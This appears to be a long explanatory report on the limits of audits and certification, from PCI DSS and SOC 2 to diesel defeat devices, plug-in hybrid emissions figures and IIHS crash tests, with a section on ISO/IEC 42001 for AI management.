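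Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses its own risks, chooses controls and explains any it has left out. An auditor reviews the documents and then visits to check whether the company's records match them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

Auditors can rarely check everything, so they sample. Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day, but last year it forgot to close ten out of 500. An auditor who checks 25 departures at random has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. The auditor can then fairly report that the control worked in every case tested, even though an attacker could get in through any one of the forgotten accounts.

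### Two breaches at companies that had passed

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for shops across the US. An assessor found it compliant with PCI DSS in April 2008. In January 2009 Heartland disclosed that criminals had been stealing card data from its network. They got in through SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a web form that expects ordinary text. US prosecutors later said that more than 130 million card numbers were stolen from Heartland and several other companies.

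The retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. Two months later, attackers logged in with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, moved through the network and installed malware on the tills. They took data from 40 million cards. Target's monitoring software had raised alerts, but nobody acted on them in time.

An auditor can confirm that a company has installed the monitoring software a checklist requires and that someone signs the daily log, but not that whoever is on duty later will recognise a serious alert. An auditor can also miss the danger of weaknesses that attackers combine. A contractor's login and a path from the contractor's system to the tills might each look tolerable when considered separately, even though an attacker could use them together to reach the tills.

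### The reply that breached companies had stopped complying

The card industry responded that the standard had not failed. In March 2009 Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and one of its executives said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

This could well be true. An assessment describes a company at one time, and companies add servers, postpone patches and lose staff afterwards. Assessors also make mistakes and may pass a company that was never compliant.

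PCI DSS has dozens of detailed items, many of which a company must satisfy every day. Investigators who search a large network after a break-in will almost always find that the company violated one of them. If the industry then counts the company as noncompliant, almost no breach can be evidence against the standard. But the bank or customer had to decide whom to trust before the breach, when all they had was the certificate.

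A fairer test would be to inspect unbreached certified companies just as thoroughly. If most of them also broke some requirement, a violation at Heartland would explain little about its breach.

### An online shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues came close to running that test. They built a working online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect, and hired six scanning services to certify it. After each scan, they fixed only what the service insisted on and resubmitted the site until it passed. The remaining flaws showed how little each service required.

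| Scanner | Approved by the card council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left on the certified site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (shared system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. None detected that customers' login details could be sent unencrypted or found either of the two SQL injection flaws. Criminals had used the same kind of flaw to break into Heartland a decade earlier.

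In other cases, scanners found a flaw but did not require a fix. For example, all of them detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which is an automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required the shop to fix it.

The services do seem to have tried, as each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many of them attempts to find flaws such as SQL injection. Four specialised website scanners did little better, finding only one of the two SQL injection flaws between them. A scanning service has to pass a test on the council's own flawed website to be approved, so the approved services had passed a narrow test too. The council told the researchers that it keeps changing this website to stop services from learning the answers.

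The experiment also offers some evidence in favour of scanning, since a shop that used Scanner 2 would have had to remove most of its detectable flaws. But a bank that sees only a pass can't tell this shop from one that used Scanner 3. Price is a poor guide too, since Scanner 1 charged $2,995 a year and Scanner 4 charged $495 for a scan by the same system. Some services forbid customers to publish test results, so Rahaman and colleagues named none of them.

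The researchers then ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 live websites that took card payments. Of these, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification.

Rahaman and colleagues assumed that the sites behind that figure had passed their scans, because banks require it, but didn't check. Much of the figure also comes from the 63% of sites that had one fairly technical problem, loading scripts from elsewhere without verifying that nobody had altered them. Only 14% let sensitive information be sent unencrypted, and 5% exposed a database to the internet.

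Even so, the survey weakens the card industry's reply. Violations seem to be common among shops, most of which had presumably not been breached recently, so finding a violation at a breached company is weak evidence that noncompliance caused the breach. Large payment processors, however, get on-site audits and may have fewer violations than these shops.

### Why a seal can attract the wrong companies

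Companies also choose whether to apply for voluntary certificates, so those that are certified can be worse than average as a group. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared the safety ratings of websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. The ratings were based on whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

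Economists call this adverse selection. The people most eager to take up an offer are the ones the other side least wants. A dishonest shop gains a lot from a seal, while a famous shop gains little because customers already trust it. If the issuer barely checks, the seal costs the dishonest shop no more than it costs any other shop.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 websites are dishonest, and 20% of the dishonest sites but only 10% of the honest ones apply for a seal. The issuer then receives 6 dishonest applicants and 97 honest ones. If it accepts them all, 5.8% of the sealed sites are dishonest, almost double the overall rate of 3%. If it catches half of the dishonest applicants, the rate among sealed sites falls to 3%, and shoppers learn nothing about a site's honesty from its seal. The issuer has to catch more than half for a sealed site to be more likely to be honest than the average site.

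Edelman's results fit this explanation. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its holders were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. The safety ratings measured something other than the privacy practices TRUSTe certified, so some sealed sites may have kept their privacy promises and still offered harmful downloads. Shoppers who took the seal as a sign of general honesty were misled whether or not the sites kept those promises.

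### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment on industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

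Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The factories chose and paid their auditors, much as manufacturers choose and pay notified bodies in the EU. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. They chose these factories' auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

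Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The researchers' own measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the earlier false reports. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. This is strong evidence that an honest audit against a fixed limit can reduce harm.

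The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the source of the fee and how much from the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements would also be harder to arrange for security audits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a week later, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company's plan for handling incidents is adequate.

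### Hundreds of SOC 2 reports with the same wording

Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports face similar pressures. The Journal of Accountancy describes software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours and refer customers to networks of accounting firms, some of which sign large numbers of reports. Accountants told the journal that competition on speed and price pushes firms to cut corners.

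In 2026 an anonymous group of customers alleged that one vendor, the US startup Delve, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that accounting firms signed them without real checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The group analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found the same distinctive sentence in 493 of them.

All 259 Type II reports contained the same explanation of why the auditor could not test the response to security incidents, with the same word missing: "because there no security incidents reported". They also all stated that the client had made no significant changes to key roles and had lost no customers during the audit period. According to DeepDelver, some drafts contained test results and a favourable conclusion before the client had described its system.

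Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, that customers can choose their auditors, and that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. The allegations were still unproven in late May 2026, according to Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026). Chio runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers and therefore has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2.

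Many small software companies work in similar ways, so templates could explain identical descriptions of security measures, but they are a poor explanation for identical test results. If the leaked files are genuine, it is hard to believe that accountants separately examined 259 companies and found that none had lost a customer.

A customer who read only one of these reports would have been unlikely to notice. The AICPA has since told the reviewers who check accounting firms' work to compare reports with one another. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may examine about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners at the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt them to each client, the work fails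 to meet professional standards.

### Evidence that basic controls help

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme shows that a checklist can involve more than paperwork. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire that an outside body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's computers.

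In *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (2019), Jose Such and colleagues assessed how well the controls would protect small-business networks against attacks on 200 vulnerabilities, all exploitable over the internet with widely available tools. The controls stopped most of the attacks. The study deliberately concentrated on common attacks, so it provides little evidence of how well the controls would work against a skilled group willing to spend months attacking one company.

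The British government also reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of this difference probably comes from selection in the opposite direction to Edelman's, since companies that get Cyber Essentials may already be more careful than their competitors. But the technical study also suggests that Cyber Essentials helps, and its result doesn't depend on which companies apply.

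The scheme's modest aim probably helps. Each of the five controls blocks a known type of attack, and an assessor can test most of them directly on a computer. A company that takes the certificate to mean "protected against common internet attacks" will be roughly right.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies can now obtain a similar certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The requirements cover leadership, planning, risk management, day-to-day operation, performance reviews and improvement. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) stresses that ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems.

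An auditor might ask the developer of a chatbot for its procedure for assessing a new model's risks, then look at the records for three recent releases. Following the procedure each time supports certification. The auditor doesn't have to ask the chatbot any questions, and the certificate doesn't mean that the chatbot refuses to help with a crime or gives sound medical advice.

Unlike a Common Criteria certificate, this one also stays in force when the product changes. A company can replace its model with a completely different one the day after the audit and remain certified, as long as it follows its procedures. This makes sense for a certificate about management, but it means the certificate can't be direct evidence about any particular model.

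Passing a checklist audit is still indirect evidence of safety. A company that records incidents and makes someone responsible for them will probably notice a dangerous fault sooner than one that doesn't. How much sooner depends on how well the procedures work, which a pass doesn't show.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) illustrate this in *CEDAR-42001* with an invented operator of self-driving vehicles. They split the standard into 159 audit questions and also rated how consistently the operator carried out, monitored and improved each practice. Of the audit entries, 89.9% conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those reached the "high assurance" category. Under other reasonable definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. The operator is fictional, so these numbers don't measure how real companies perform, but the example shows how a procedure that someone wrote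 last month and one that staff have tested and improved for years can both pass.

Testing the AI system itself can reveal problems that a review of documents would miss. Autischer and colleagues rebuilt a program that recognises emotions from faces and assessed it with a detailed catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The program's training and test data lacked the race and age information needed to judge whether it treated groups fairly, and technical tests showed that it performed inconsistently. Working through the catalogue led the team to change the data and make specific improvements to the model. The team then judged, assessing its own work, that the model met the criteria for reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six areas.

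Accountants are moving towards assessing AI systems as well as the companies behind them. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, which they expect to launch fully in early 2027.

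## Emissions approval and cars that recognised the test

Carmakers could prepare for the old European emissions test years in advance because it followed the same second-by-second pattern for every car. A company expecting a security audit, by contrast, doesn't know which records the auditor will pick.

### Twenty minutes on rollers

Until 2017, new car models in the EU got their official emissions figures from the New European Driving Cycle. A technician put the car on rollers in a laboratory at 20 to 30°C and drove it through a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, or 11 km. The accelerations were gentle, and the car reached 120 km/h only briefly. The cycle did not include steep hills or freezing weather.

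Diesel cars had to stay within a limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that harm health and help form ozone and fine particles. The EU's Euro 5 standard allowed 180 milligrams per kilometre, and its successor, Euro 6, allowed 80.

*Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* (Meyer, Bernard and colleagues, 2023) reports that manufacturers selected the cars and did most of the testing, either themselves or through technical companies they hired. A pass earned type approval for the whole model.

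### Why diesels polluted more on the road

Most diesel cars of the period limited nitrogen oxides by exhaust gas recirculation, in which a valve sends some of the exhaust back into the engine. Exhaust contains little oxygen, so the fuel burns at a lower temperature and less nitrogen oxide forms. Recirculation also increases fuel consumption and soot, as the judge in a large English lawsuit explains (Cockerill, 2026, in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*). A manufacturer therefore has a reason to recirculate more exhaust during the test than at other times. This is easy to arrange because a computer continually adjusts the valve.

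Part of the gap between laboratory and road came from legal tuning. Engineers made the controls work well at the speeds and loads in the test cycle and had less reason to tune them for fast motorway driving. For carbon dioxide tests, a manufacturer could also submit a car with low-resistance tyres and a fully charged battery, which reduced the engine's work. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the average gap between official and actual carbon dioxide emissions at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. Manufacturers could have caused much of that growth without cheating, by getting better at the test.

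Some manufacturers also reduced exhaust recirculation outside a certain range of air temperatures, known as a thermal window. In cases before the EU's Court of Justice, the window ran from 15 to 33°C. This covers every temperature allowed in the laboratory test, but much of Europe is colder than 15°C for much of the year. Manufacturers replied that recirculation in the cold clogs the engine with deposits. This is a real problem, but a window chosen only to pass the test would have been similar.

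Other software detected the test itself. A laboratory can expose a thermal window by repeating the cycle at 10°C, but a car whose software recognises the cycle may pass in every laboratory that runs it.

### How Volkswagen's software worked

Volkswagen's defeat device first checked whether the car was being tested. According to Meyer and colleagues, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On the test rollers, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still and the speed follows a published pattern, which hardly ever happens on a real journey.

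The engine ran in a mode that kept nitrogen oxides low while the signals matched a test, and the software switched to another mode when they stopped matching. The computer in these engines controlled exhaust recirculation by setting a target for the amount of fresh air entering the cylinders. A higher target makes the valve close further, so less exhaust returns, the fuel burns hotter and more nitrogen oxides come out of the tailpipe. The driver would notice nothing wrong and might even use less fuel.

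The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, exposed the gap almost by accident. In 2013 it arranged tests of three diesel cars in the US to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real use. Researchers fitted portable instruments to the exhausts and drove the cars on ordinary streets and highways. ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate* reports that nitrogen oxide emissions from the Volkswagen Jetta and Passat were up to 35 times the legal limit.

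ICCT published the results in 2014, passed them to regulators in California and at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and alerted Volkswagen to a possible problem. The regulators investigated, and in September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using illegal defeat devices. The case eventually covered about half a million cars in the US and cost the company more than $34 billion.

The road test worked because ordinary driving gave the software no sign that emissions were being measured. The test showed that the cars polluted far too much, but a further investigation was needed to establish that software was responsible.

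Meyer and colleagues describe an emissions pattern that suggests a defeat device and can be detected without reading the car's code. In some cars, emissions rise when the car leaves the test conditions and stay high even after those conditions return, until a particular event resets the system. Cold air alone would be an odd explanation, since its effect should fade as the air warms.

### Courts disagree about what a defeat device is

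By 2023, nobody had definitively found another manufacturer using a device like Volkswagen's, according to Meyer and colleagues. The legal argument since then has mostly been about thermal windows and similar settings.

EU law defines a defeat device as a part of the design that senses temperature, speed or anything else "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls operate, and that makes them less effective in normal use. The Court of Justice reads this broadly. It ruled in 2020 that only an immediate risk of damage that makes driving hazardous can excuse a defeat device, and that preventing clogging or ageing cannot. In 2022 it ruled that manufacturers cannot justify a device that operates for most of the year in normal driving.

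The High Court in London reached a different conclusion in July 2026, in claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars from many manufacturers. *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the court's summary of the judgment, states that a defeat device must be intended to make the emissions controls work better when it senses the test. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough.

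The owners argued that a car contained a prohibited device if it cut exhaust gas recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two, at −10°C. Cockerill, the judge, thought this reading would make practically every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel illegal, but also observed that some manufacturers' arguments came close to letting them do whatever they liked as long as the car passed the test.

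Leigh Day (2026), a law firm representing the owners, counts three cars with prohibited devices among the 20 sample vehicles. The High Court said that a broader definition of a prohibited device would have covered more devices, including some in cars from each of the main manufacturers on trial, although most of the allegations would still have failed.

The two sides agreed that the law did not require these cars to meet the emissions limits outside the approval test. The limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre applied only to a short drive in a laboratory, which may surprise anyone who bought a "Euro 6" diesel for its clean exhaust.

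### How common the gap was

After the Volkswagen case, governments and independent groups started testing diesels on the road. ICCT's *Road tested* combines results for 541 cars. On average, Euro 5 cars emitted 4.1 times their limit for nitrogen oxides, and Euro 6 cars emitted 4.5 times theirs. Only 10% of the Euro 6 cars tested would have met the limit on the road, and the worst emitted 12 times the limit.

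Average road emissions roughly halved between Euro 5 and Euro 6, from about 740 to 360 milligrams per kilometre. Those multiples rose because the limit fell by more. Roadside measurements in the UK, using a different method, also found that Euro 6 diesels emitted about half as much nitrogen oxide as Euro 5 diesels for the same amount of fuel. The laboratory limit apparently helped to reduce road emissions, even though hardly any cars met it in use.

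Earlier limits had achieved much less. According to the OECD, the European limit fell by a factor of five between Euro 1 and Euro 5, while actual emissions stayed roughly constant. A city that used the official figures to plan its air quality would have expected a large improvement that did not happen.

### What "suspicious" and "extreme" emissions mean

Meyer and colleagues at ICCT went back to the test results to estimate how many cars had devices that the Court of Justice would now consider prohibited. They judged each result against two thresholds. "Suspicious" emissions suggest a prohibited device is likely, and "extreme" emissions suggest one is almost certainly present.

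The thresholds depend on how much a test differed from the approval test. If a laboratory repeats the approval cycle with a window rolled down, emissions should barely change. A somewhat faster or colder test can reasonably produce higher emissions. Starting with a warm engine should lower them, because the controls work fully from the beginning. For road tests, the researchers used petrol cars as a guide to how much emissions rise in a fleet that mostly complies.

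The table shows the thresholds for government tests and the number of Euro 6 models that exceeded them at least once. All these models predate on-road approval testing.

| Test | Suspicious | Extreme | Suspicious models | Extreme models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical to the approval test | Over 1.1 times the car's approval result | Over 1.3 times the limit | 33 of 58 | 21 of 58 |
| Modified, for example 10% faster | Over 1.5 times the approval result | Over 3 times the limit | 86 of 91 | 61 of 91 |
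| Started with a warm engine | Over 0.6 times the approval result | Over 3 times the limit | 54 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| On the road | Over 2.1 times the limit | Over 4 times the limit | 53 of 61 | 34 of 61 |

The warm-engine results are the hardest to explain innocently. Cars tested with a warm engine should emit less than in the official test, but 57% of the Euro 6 models emitted more than 1.5 times their approval result in at least one warm-engine test.

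Across all their data, Meyer and colleagues found suspicious emissions in 77% to 100% of cases and extreme emissions in 40% to 75%. The ranges reflect different kinds of data rather than statistical uncertainty. The data include individual government tests, averages for each model in independent road tests, and averages for each engine family from roadside sensors. The counts in the table somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a model that governments tested ten times had more chances to exceed a threshold than one they tested once.

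High emissions can't prove that a car contains a defeat device. A car with cheap, undersized emission controls might pass the gentle laboratory cycle and fail badly on a motorway without sensing anything. The High Court was also sceptical of inferring a defeat device from high emissions, and held that claimants must prove that a particular setting made the controls less effective. It added that desktop analysis without test data would usually not be enough.

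The manufacturers' own explanations are better evidence of the cause. For 66 models, they told authorities in interviews about strategies that Meyer and colleagues consider prohibited under the European rulings. Nearly 50 of those models changed their emission controls in cold weather. The evidence as a whole shows that very high road emissions were normal and that settings of this kind were common, but not that most manufacturers had software that recognised the test.

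### On-road tests cut emissions sharply

The EU began requiring a road test for approval in September 2017 and extended the requirement to all new passenger cars by 2019. In the test, a car drives on public roads, typically for about 90 minutes, while portable equipment measures its exhaust. The EU also replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP).

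Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025), in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, measured the effect by following cars in Slovenia in 2011, 2017 and 2023. Their instruments sampled the air behind each car, for about a minute and a half in the later campaigns. Exhaust thins out as it spreads, but nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide thin out together, so the ratio between them shows how much nitrogen oxide the car emits for each kilogram of fuel. The researchers used the number plate to look up the car's age and emissions standard.

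Median nitrogen oxide emissions were 86% lower in diesels approved with the road test than in the Euro 6 diesels approved just before it, although the legal limit was the same for both groups. The newer diesels emitted about as much nitrogen oxide as petrol cars, or less.

The newer cars had also had less time to wear out, and by then every manufacturer knew what cheating had cost Volkswagen. The study measured only 122 diesel cars and light vans in 2023, across all emissions standards, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But larger datasets show the same trend. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) reports that, according to roadside measurements across Europe from 2013 to 2023, the change to road tests finally brought diesels into compliance. Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not*, used electric cars as a reference for near-zero emissions and found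 that well-maintained diesels of the latest Euro 6 generation emit too little for a common roadside sensor to measure reliably.

This is some of the best evidence that a better approval test can make products safer. Manufacturers could evidently build much cleaner diesels for ordinary buyers, and did so once approval depended on it.

### What the road test still leaves out

Meyer and colleagues point out that the road test also excludes some driving, such as climbs and accelerations beyond set limits. Checks on cars already in use stop at five years or 100,000 km, although many cars last far longer. The ICCT reports that even diesels certified to the best standards sometimes emit two to four times the limit.

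Owners can also disable a vehicle's emissions controls. Many newer diesels inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Refilling and repairing the system costs money, so some owners, particularly of lorries, fit a device that sends false signals to make the vehicle behave as if the system were working. An approval test on a new vehicle can't prevent this. Roadside sensors and chase cars can help find these vehicles, and they can also measure emissions without the driver or the car's software detecting it.

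The new test also did not reduce emissions from cars already sold. In Slovenia, median nitrogen oxide emissions from all the diesel cars measured fell by only about 29% between 2017 and 2023, because so many older ones were still in use. ICCT estimates that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions were still on European roads in 2025, including 11 million with extreme emissions. It also cites an estimate by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air that suspiciously high diesel emissions caused 124,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2024. That estimate depends on the threshold the researchers used for suspicious emissions, but even a much lower death toll would be serious.

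### Plug-in hybrids and an assumption about drivers

An official emissions figure can be badly wrong even if no software reacts to the test. Plug-in hybrids have a battery that owners can charge from a socket, plus a petrol or diesel engine. The laboratory measures carbon dioxide with the battery charged and again with it empty, then combines the two results:

official figure = *u* × emissions with a charged battery + (1 − *u*) × emissions with an empty battery

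Here *u* is the utility factor, the share of driving that regulators assume people do on a charged battery. It rises with the car's electric range. Suppose a car emits nothing with a charged battery and 150 grams per kilometre with an empty one. If *u* is 84%, the official figure is 24 grams. If the owner seldom plugs in and does only 30% of their driving on a charged battery, the same car emits 105 grams, even though the laboratory measured everything correctly.

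Regulators can now check the assumption, because new cars have had to carry fuel consumption meters since 2021. The European Environment Agency collects the readings, and its latest dataset covers 9.03 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed the plug-in hybrids in these data. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* (2026) gives these averages in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre:

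| Year of registration | Official figure | On the road | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

The ratio rose mostly because the official figure fell. If that figure had stayed at 28 grams, the 2024 cars would have emitted about 5.2 times their rating.

T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but Díaz and colleagues reached a similar result from the previous dataset. They found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 401% more than their official figures, compared with 19% more for other cars with engines. They attribute the gap mainly to the assumed share of electric driving. The engine can run even when the battery is charged. The Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds* describes research in which engines burned fuel for almost a third of the distance driven in electric mode, because the electric motors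 were too weak to power the cars alone.

The error affects EU climate targets for carmakers as well as showroom labels, because the targets use the official figures. Average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that actual emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated road emissions by 1%.

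In 2025, the EU lowered the share of driving it assumes plug-in hybrids do on electricity. T&E's *Still smoking* (2026) found that longer electric range in upgraded models offset three quarters of the resulting rise in their official emissions. T&E counts this as evidence that the correction led to better cars, which is partly right because a bigger battery lets a willing owner drive further without petrol. But a longer range also raises the assumed electric share again, whether or not owners plug in more often, and T&E itself links the widening gap between official and real-world emissions to heavier, more powerful cars with longer ranges.

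A further correction was due to start on 29 November 2026. The day before, the European Commission proposed keeping the 2025 values for long-range plug-in hybrids until 2030 and then switching to data from real driving (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). The Commission says the freeze would preserve continuity and reduce paperwork for carmakers. Member states are due to vote on it on 8 December, according to LeRaffl's *Good on Paper* (2026). If they agree, the official figures for these cars will be based for three more years on an assumption that data from the cars' own meters has already shown to be wrong.

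## Crash ratings and the parts of the car they did not test

IIHS, the insurers' research body, rates the crash safety of cars for consumers. Its ratings have no legal force, so a car with a poor rating can stay on sale. They are useful here because IIHS has repeatedly tested models with its best rating on something the rating did not cover.

The law sets minimum safety standards for cars. US carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the federal standards, while Europe requires type approval. IIHS grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor so that buyers can compare them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also publishes consumer ratings, but according to Kelley Blue Book, NHTSA has to go through a lengthy process and hear from the industry before it changes a test. IIHS says the moving barrier in NHTSA's side test still resembles the front of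 a 1970s car.

IIHS buys the cars it crashes from dealers, so a maker can't hand-pick them as makers did for the old European emissions test.

### Seven SUVs hit on the other side

By 2012 nearly every new car had a good rating in the moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with that rating involved only a small part of the front.

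IIHS therefore added the small overlap test, in which 25% of the car's front width hits a barrier. The main crumple structures sit in the middle half of the front end, so a blow to the corner misses most of them and can push the wheel back into the driver's footwell. Only about 10% of the first cars tested earned a good rating.

Carmakers responded quickly. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) reports that 13 had already redesigned models. Some reinforced the occupant compartment, some added energy-absorbing fender structures, and some added parts that push the car sideways during the crash.

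But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. The table shows the result for each of the seven good-rated small SUVs that it tested on the passenger's side in 2016.

| SUV | Looked the same on both sides | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver-side test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
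| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. Engineers could see the difference in the Rogue and the RAV4 after removing the bumper covers, but not in the Forester or the CX-5. IIHS thinks the makers of those two probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side only, which would not be visible.

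Cars are also naturally asymmetrical. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. In the CR-V and the Tucson, the most intrusion occurred in the passenger's footwell, which has no such bracing. In both cars, the difference between the two sides was small enough to be normal variation between tests. That leaves four of the seven SUVs with a clear structural difference between the sides.

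In the Encore, by contrast, the dummy at risk was the driver, on the side away from the barrier. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, concluded that passenger-side tests might need a driver dummy too, and the test IIHS later adopted has one.

IIHS was partly responsible for the gap because it had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner. Becky Mueller, who led the study, said in *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* that consumers expect a good rating to apply to both sides of the vehicle.

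As a spot check, IIHS also crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side in the older moderate overlap test, which uses a 40% overlap. Both would have earned good ratings, with little difference from the driver's side. Mueller's explanation is that many models also sell in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the moderate overlap test on that side. A maker that sells one design worldwide therefore has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so makers didn't have the same reason to protect the right side against that type of crash.

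This fits the results, but two cars can't rule out another explanation. A 40% overlap involves more of the main crumple structure, so whatever the RAV4 lacked on the right may have mattered less.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) describes the first group, in which ten cars earned good ratings, one acceptable and two marginal. No car had a marginal or poor score for structure. In the two marginal cars, the passenger dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard. These were midsize cars rather than small SUVs, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

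### A tougher side test

The side test, in which a moving barrier hits the driver's side of a stationary car, had also become easy to pass. About one model in five earned a good rating when the test began in 2003, and more than 95% of new vehicles have earned one since 2014. Yet a quarter of the people who died in side crashes in 2016 were in good-rated vehicles, according to *Comparison of Higher Severity Side Impact Tests of IIHS-Good-Rated Vehicles* by Mueller, Arbelaez and colleagues.

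By then, good-rated vehicles made up 40% of registered vehicles and had about half as many side-crash deaths per vehicle as the rest, but there was still plenty of room for improvement.

To see whether just making the IIHS barrier heavier and faster would help, Mueller and colleagues crashed real vehicles, including a pickup and an SUV, into good-rated cars and compared the damage with what the barrier did. The stiff frame rails of the striking vehicles pushed deep into the doors on either side of the central pillar, while the barrier pressed more evenly. The dummies' readings indicated pelvic injuries in cars hit by a pickup or SUV, but head and chest injuries in cars hit by the barrier.

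Most of the people injured in the real crashes the researchers examined had pelvic injuries and few had head injuries, as the pickup and SUV tests would suggest. More than half also had chest injuries, which only the barrier tests had predicted. Neither set-up predicted the injuries perfectly, but a heavier version of the old barrier might well have led carmakers to strengthen the wrong parts.

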